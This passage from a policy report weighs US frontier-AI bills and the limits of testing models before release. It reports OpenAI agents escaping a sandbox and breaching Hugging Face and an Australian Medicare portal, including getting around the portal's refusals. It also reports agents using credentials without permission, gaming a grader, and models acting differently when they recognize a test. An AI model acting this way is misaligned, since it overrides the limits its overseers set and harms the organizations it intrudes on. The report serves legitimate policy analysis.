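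*Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the FRONTIER Act informs the government of many more problems than it can act on. Developers must report stolen weights, loss of control, and models that deceive them to get around monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed. But the Secretary can suspend a model only when the danger could be catastrophic. If a model repeatedly broke into small companies' networks, its developer might have to file many reports without the Secretary ever ordering a suspension.

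Supporters of a narrow power share Castro and Londoño's fear of political abuse. To prevent it, Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* favors defining catastrophe clearly, as Anthropic's draft does, and requiring a judge to approve any halt. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) also proposes that the government go through the courts, though its plan covers development and internal use as well as release.

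Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but would have officials halt the model first and argue in court afterward, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. Its short provisional orders limit the harm from a mistaken halt, though 45 days is still a long time in a market where developers often release new models every few months. Once a model is in use, a halt can only limit the damage. A requirement that applies to every covered model gives developers a stronger incentive to do safety work before release than a power that officials may never use.

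### Who writes the rules

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, calls Amodei's approach a "DMV for AI," after the offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts long waits for tests and rules that end up serving the largest companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a cofounder of the AI video start-up Argil, has a similar complaint about Amodei's essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks regulation for companies that can afford large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep others out.

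The coverage threshold gives this objection some support. A critic quoted by Hot Air points out that Anthropic's draft defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations. California and New York use 10^26, and the critic puts today's leading models at about 10^27. A threshold as low as the draft's would cover models far behind the frontier, which may pose little catastrophic risk.

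But the computing figure alone does not show that small companies would bear the cost. Anthropic's June framework also limited its rules to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duties for far larger companies. The fixed costs of drug approval can keep competitors out, but the law here would exempt most competitors until their revenue or spending was large.

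Incumbents could still benefit in other ways. They will know more than officials about what tests are possible, and may recommend the ones they already pass. Like Whirlpool in Puller's example, they may also favor strict rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Their motives matter less if officials can check independently that the required tests measure something dangerous.

### China and published weights

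Hot Air argues that Amodei's law would bind only American companies while Chinese developers kept publishing new models almost every month. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on November 4, scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of model performance. Chinese models can be up to 30 times cheaper to use.

Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if Chinese developers were not delayed. The loss could be smaller, because Amodei's waiting period would apply only to using a new model for AI research other than safety work, and customers could use the model in the meantime. But the delays could add up if every generation of American models had to wait and Chinese models did not.

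According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside a safety law. Such a law could also protect the American lead by requiring developers to guard their models' weights from theft. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing them. If so, American advances also help China when the weights are poorly protected, and a delay to improve security may shrink the lead less than it seems to.

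The FRONTIER Act covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," so a Chinese company that offered a frontier model to Americans could fall under it. The American government could probably stop that company's official American service, but it would struggle to collect a fine or send an evaluator into a laboratory in China. American developers would therefore face much stronger enforcement than their Chinese competitors.

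Once a model's weights are published, an order would be less effective even against an American developer. If Heron's developer published its weights and 10,000 people downloaded them before the Secretary acted, an order could stop the developer from distributing more copies but could not erase the existing ones. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted with them. It would not obviously bind someone who had downloaded the model but had no connection with the company.

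For such a model, officials have to decide before release whether to halt it. The Secretary could use Section 8 to stop the developer from publishing Heron, but only after identifying an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a released model's weights counts as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report. The developer can publish that report at the same time as the weights, which is too late for a halt. SB 1047's ban would have fitted this case better, because it applied before release and did not require the risk to be imminent.

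A foreign developer could still publish a model like the one Heron's developer had to keep closed, so the bar would reduce the number of dangerous models but not eliminate them. How much that helps depends on whether the American model is much more capable than the models people can already download. If it is, even a delay of a few months can give software companies time to fix weaknesses, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. If a Chinese model can do the same things, the main effect of the restriction is that the American developer loses customers.

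### Prospects in the new Congress

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law first. Nobody had introduced Anthropic's draft when it leaked, and Amodei's principles are still only an outline.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would permanently forbid AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

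Mowshowitz feared in October that the outgoing Republican-led Congress would use its last weeks to override state laws in return for weak federal ones. Wiblin reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Wiblin thinks they could probably get them for an AI bill.

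President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, its supporters would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects it to be hard to win those votes without weakening the rules until they do little. Narrower measures, such as security requirements for model weights and mandatory incident reports to Congress, have a better chance, and legislators could attach some of them to bills that the president can't easily veto.

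## Harm done by unreleased models in 2026 and the limits of testing before release

Most of the rules covered so far apply when a developer is ready to release a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into other organizations' computers during internal tests, before any such rule would have applied. A model may also pass its tests and then behave differently in use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

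On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it did not know which model the attacker had used.

OpenAI announced on July 21 that the agents were its own. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had been testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

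OpenAI later established that between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and took login credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected servers, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. The agents also used OpenAI's test systems to get into four accounts on other online services (OpenAI, 2026).

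A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards so that the test would measure their full ability.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to the same hacking test but decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff closed the gaps they knew about and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI stopped the test only after another alert on July 19, when the attack on Hugging Face was already over.

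The company then shut down the prototype, delayed some training, tightened its test environments and spent more on monitoring. No law required this work. Earlier that month, OpenAI had also taken a misbehaving internal model offline to build better safeguards, a decision that Mowshowitz praised. Developers sometimes act on problems in unreleased models, but OpenAI took its most drastic steps here after another company had been harmed.

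When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyze the attack, their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, the openly published Chinese model, on its own computers.

### The breach of an Australian government portal

On June 18, a different OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent, in an internal test, to research public spending on medicine. The portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals.

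The agent retrieved aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the agent as internal and without the safeguards that public models usually have.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare noticed the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24. He said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese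 calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor." OpenAI could easily pay for harm on this scale, but in Shavell's model, liability deters less when a lawsuit is unlikely. Australia could not have sued over a breach it had not noticed, so the probability of a lawsuit was close to zero until OpenAI reported itself.

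Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge quoted by Jose and Thomas, thinks governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. Enforcing them would work much better alongside a duty to report incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that in November, Australia announced plans for a regulator that could penalize developers who report incidents too slowly or refuse independent checks. The government will also consider requiring safety controls at every stage of a model's development, according to UA.News's summary of a Guardian report.

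Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists others, mostly from developers' publications. Its entries include 21 from Anthropic's system cards, 13 of which involve Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not notice or report. A developer that is no more careless than its competitors may therefore have more entries because it reports more of its incidents.

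### Why a check at release comes too late

Because of the summer's incidents, *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the law must cover development itself. The harm happened before customers had access to the prototype, so safeguards on released products could not have prevented it.

MacCarthy and Beier accept that OpenAI could have used better test environments. But they think a powerful enough model might escape from even the best environment anyone can build, so developers should postpone dangerous experiments until their control methods improve. As in the race models, no company wants to wait alone, so MacCarthy and Beier conclude that policymakers should oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research.

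The evidence from Hugging Face better supports a narrower rule. OpenAI concluded, once it knew what to look for, that the safeguards on its released products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. The agents also persisted with tasks that may have had no solution. Of the test tasks they discussed in messages to each other during the attack, 93 percent had never been solved by any OpenAI model. A rule could have required developers to monitor such tests and give agents a way to abandon a hopeless task. Neither precaution would have delayed development much, but nobody knows whether they would contain far more capable models.

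The risk of theft or accidental release is an older reason to intervene before release. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that a developer may discover a model's dangers only after building it. Even if the developer never releases the model, someone could steal it or publish it by accident. The article cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as an example.

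A release bar probably doesn't make theft more likely, since developers have to run released models on more computers. But it could increase other dangers inside the company. A developer whose model fails the test can still recover some of the model's value by using it for research. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview heavily for coding while withholding it from the public.

The developer may also have more computing power for that research. Suppose, with invented figures, that it planned to use 60 percent of its capacity to serve a new model to customers and 40 percent for research. If officials block the release and customers stay with an older model that needs half as much capacity, the developer can raise the research share to 70 percent. The rule would keep a dangerous model off the market but speed up work on its successor. However, the lost revenue would leave the developer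 with less money to buy computers for the next model.

The public would also know less about how capable the best models were. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise this concern in a November essay, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). They add that developers might avoid hacking tests if a bad result could block a model. Testing would then cause less harm, but officials would lose the evidence they need.

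### Applying the bar before training or internal use

A ban that applies before release could cover the dangers of unreleased models, but its effect would depend on which activities it exempts. SB 1047 would have forbidden some internal use of an unreasonably risky model, but it exempted training and evaluation. Most of the harm in the summer of 2026 came from an evaluation, and the agents had first escaped their restrictions during training.

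| When the bar applies | Would it have covered the summer incidents? | Evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Yes, if it required secure training and test environments | The developer's security and the behavior of its earlier models |
| Before tests that could reach outside computers | Yes | Tests of the new model in a fully isolated environment |
| Before internal use, with testing exempt | No | Most of the planned evaluations |
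| Before release | No | All evaluations, plus experience from internal use |

Developers and officials know less about a model the earlier the bar applies. Before training, officials can't test the model, so they have to judge the developer's precautions and predict the model's abilities. The law could require stricter containment for models that developers and officials expect to be more capable, just as laboratories need stricter containment for more dangerous germs.

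Rules that apply to every test would be more likely to prevent incidents like those of summer 2026 than Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which applies only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk.

Moving the tests to a government laboratory would not remove the danger. OpenAI reports that during an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 Sol used another laboratory's exposed login credential and registered accounts with outside companies, both without permission. AISI suggested that unclear instructions about internet use may have contributed. A testing protocol could make those instructions clear.

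Another proposal is to limit which models can help with AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that developers use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this work. Customers would usually get a new model before the developer could use it for research, which would remove the perverse incentive in the computing example. Amodei proposes a much shorter wait of 60 to 90 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks that wait would still let progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

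These limits could also delay safety research. Researchers need capable models to study how such models misbehave, and developers sometimes deliberately build dangerous versions to improve their defenses. A nine-month wait would keep safety teams from using the newest models to find flaws or monitor other models. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

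Evasion would be a serious risk because the same research often improves both safety and capability. A project that makes models better at following instructions would also make the product more useful, but a developer could describe it as safety work. Officials would know less about the project than the developer, so they would struggle to challenge that description.

AI Futures Project proposes that developers reserve part of their computing power for safety research and publish the results and most of the code. For example, a $10 million project might give its developer a $30 million advantage if it stayed secret. Most of that advantage disappears once competitors can copy the project, so the developer has little reason to run it under the safety exemption. But the publication requirement could discourage useful safety work that would reveal how the developer's best models are built. The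 group therefore suggests starting with about 5 percent of computing power, allowing some secrets, and raising the share to perhaps 25 percent if the arrangement works.

An early bar could also face lawsuits. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that an approval system may raise issues of procedural due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures. Those procedures would matter especially to developers if an official could stop a project before there was a model to test.

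### Models that recognize a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it much as it will after release. A model may behave differently if it can recognize that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. It might recognize a test from an artificial scenario, an unusually tidy set of files or a familiar question. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to behave differently during testing, but an AI model could learn to do so in training without anyone intending it.

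Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 5 percent of real tasks, but in only 0.1 percent of tests that it recognizes. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, evaluators will see a failure rate of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

The model would meet a limit of 1 percent, although its real failure rate is five times that. More tests of the same kind would not help, because evaluators would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. If the tests were more realistic and the model recognized only 45 percent of them, the measured rate would rise to about 2.8 percent and the model would exceed the limit.

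The Hugging Face incident shows that models already reason about how evaluators will grade them. According to OpenAI, some agents had read the test's published paper and code and concluded that the right answers might not be enough, because the grader would also check how they had found them. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

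In this case, thinking about the grader made the agents behave worse, so this is not evidence that they hid bad behavior to pass a safety test. But a model that can work out what a grader wants might also do so on a safety test, and evaluators would find that harder to notice because the result would look like good behavior.

Evaluators can look for signs that a model suspects a test by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found this reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehavior in its Astra model than in the previous one. If the decline continues, evaluators will find it harder to tell whether a model behaved well because it is safe or because it suspected a test.

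Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method that has a new model respond to past conversations, with private information protected. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that this improved OpenAI's predictions of how models would behave after launch and made the models less likely to recognize a test. For coding agents, the method simulates the use of outside tools, which also keeps the agents away from real systems. But past conversations can't include new kinds of attack, and few would resemble the rare situations in which a model might cause a catastrophe.

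### Approval that hides a continuing danger

Westover and Sheffield object to a system in which a developer must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. If the developer fails to convince them, it must halt development until it answers their concerns. This is stricter than a rule that only blocks release, but Westover still expects it to fail.

The essay first assumes that a test can always show whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. Even then, a foreign government could steal the model or the methods behind it. A developer might also come so close to a dangerous level of capability that it could not stop in time. Competitors may not believe a promise to stop later, but slowing down now would give them a reason to cooperate.

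Real auditors would have no such test. Westover and Sheffield argue that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of causing great harm is safe. The auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while companies and governments pressed them to let progress continue. They might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore predict that dangerous models would pass, and that approval would make them look safe.

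They would prefer rules that don't depend on judging each model, such as a six-month wait before using a new model for AI research or a cap on the computing power developers use for that research. Auditors could check compliance more easily. But such rules don't reward safety work, because a developer that made its model much safer would have to wait just as long as one that did nothing.

A few months earlier, AI Futures Project had acknowledged this advantage of judging companies individually. It proposed that several outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's operations over a set period, and that the government average their estimates and enforce a limit. A company could stay under the limit by choosing safer methods or paying for better monitoring. The group called this its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that it would take more preparation and that companies would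 press assessors for low estimates. Westover and Sheffield also want a science of risk assessment, but they do not want to wait for it before slowing development.

The group's example also shows how much danger an approved company might still pose. It suggests a limit of roughly a 1 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover per company each month. If three companies stayed exactly at that limit for a year and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be

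1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30%.

The group chose this limit because it doubts that the United States could get the risk much lower while staying ahead of China. A certificate that a company had met the limit would therefore be weak evidence that the company was safe in the ordinary sense.

### How evaluators could get better evidence

Embedded evaluators could watch how a company responds to alerts during training and internal use. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent organization, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they published a 91-page report. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13 (Fortune, 2026). An evaluator already working inside the company might have seen the warnings in May and June. To prevent the attack, that evaluator would also have needed the authority to stop the test, or a quick way to reach someone who had it.

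Wasil and colleagues proposed several kinds of evidence, which together would make it harder for a model to pass by recognizing one kind of test. Training records could be especially useful. After the attack, OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the prototype. An evaluator who saw that trend would have had reason for concern even if the model did well in its final tests.

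Monitoring after release can catch behavior that no test produced, as well as problems that arise when customers modify a model or connect it to new tools. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which a small amount of extra training, which could cost as little as $200, removed a model's safeguards. But monitoring does not cover copies that people run privately, and it may reveal a catastrophe too late. The Medicare breach shows that the results also have to reach the people at risk quickly.

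Officials could also refuse release when the evidence is unclear. If 1,000 test runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. But if the model seemed to recognize 900 of those runs as tests, officials could count only the other 100, and could then conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. A developer that had to show a rate below 1 percent would need to design about 200 more runs that the model did not recognize as tests, and see no failures in them. This rule would give developers a reason to make tests more realistic, but it would work only while evaluators could tell which runs the model had recognized.

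This approach also reverses part of Westover and Sheffield's argument. If nobody can show that a dangerous model is safe, a strict regulator would approve no such model, and the threshold would amount to a ban. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that a system based on safety cases might stop development for too long, though they consider this a smaller danger than false approval. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision showed that doubt can lead to useful work when suitable safeguards are within reach. If none are, officials would have to keep refusing models that companies had already spent billions of dollars to build.
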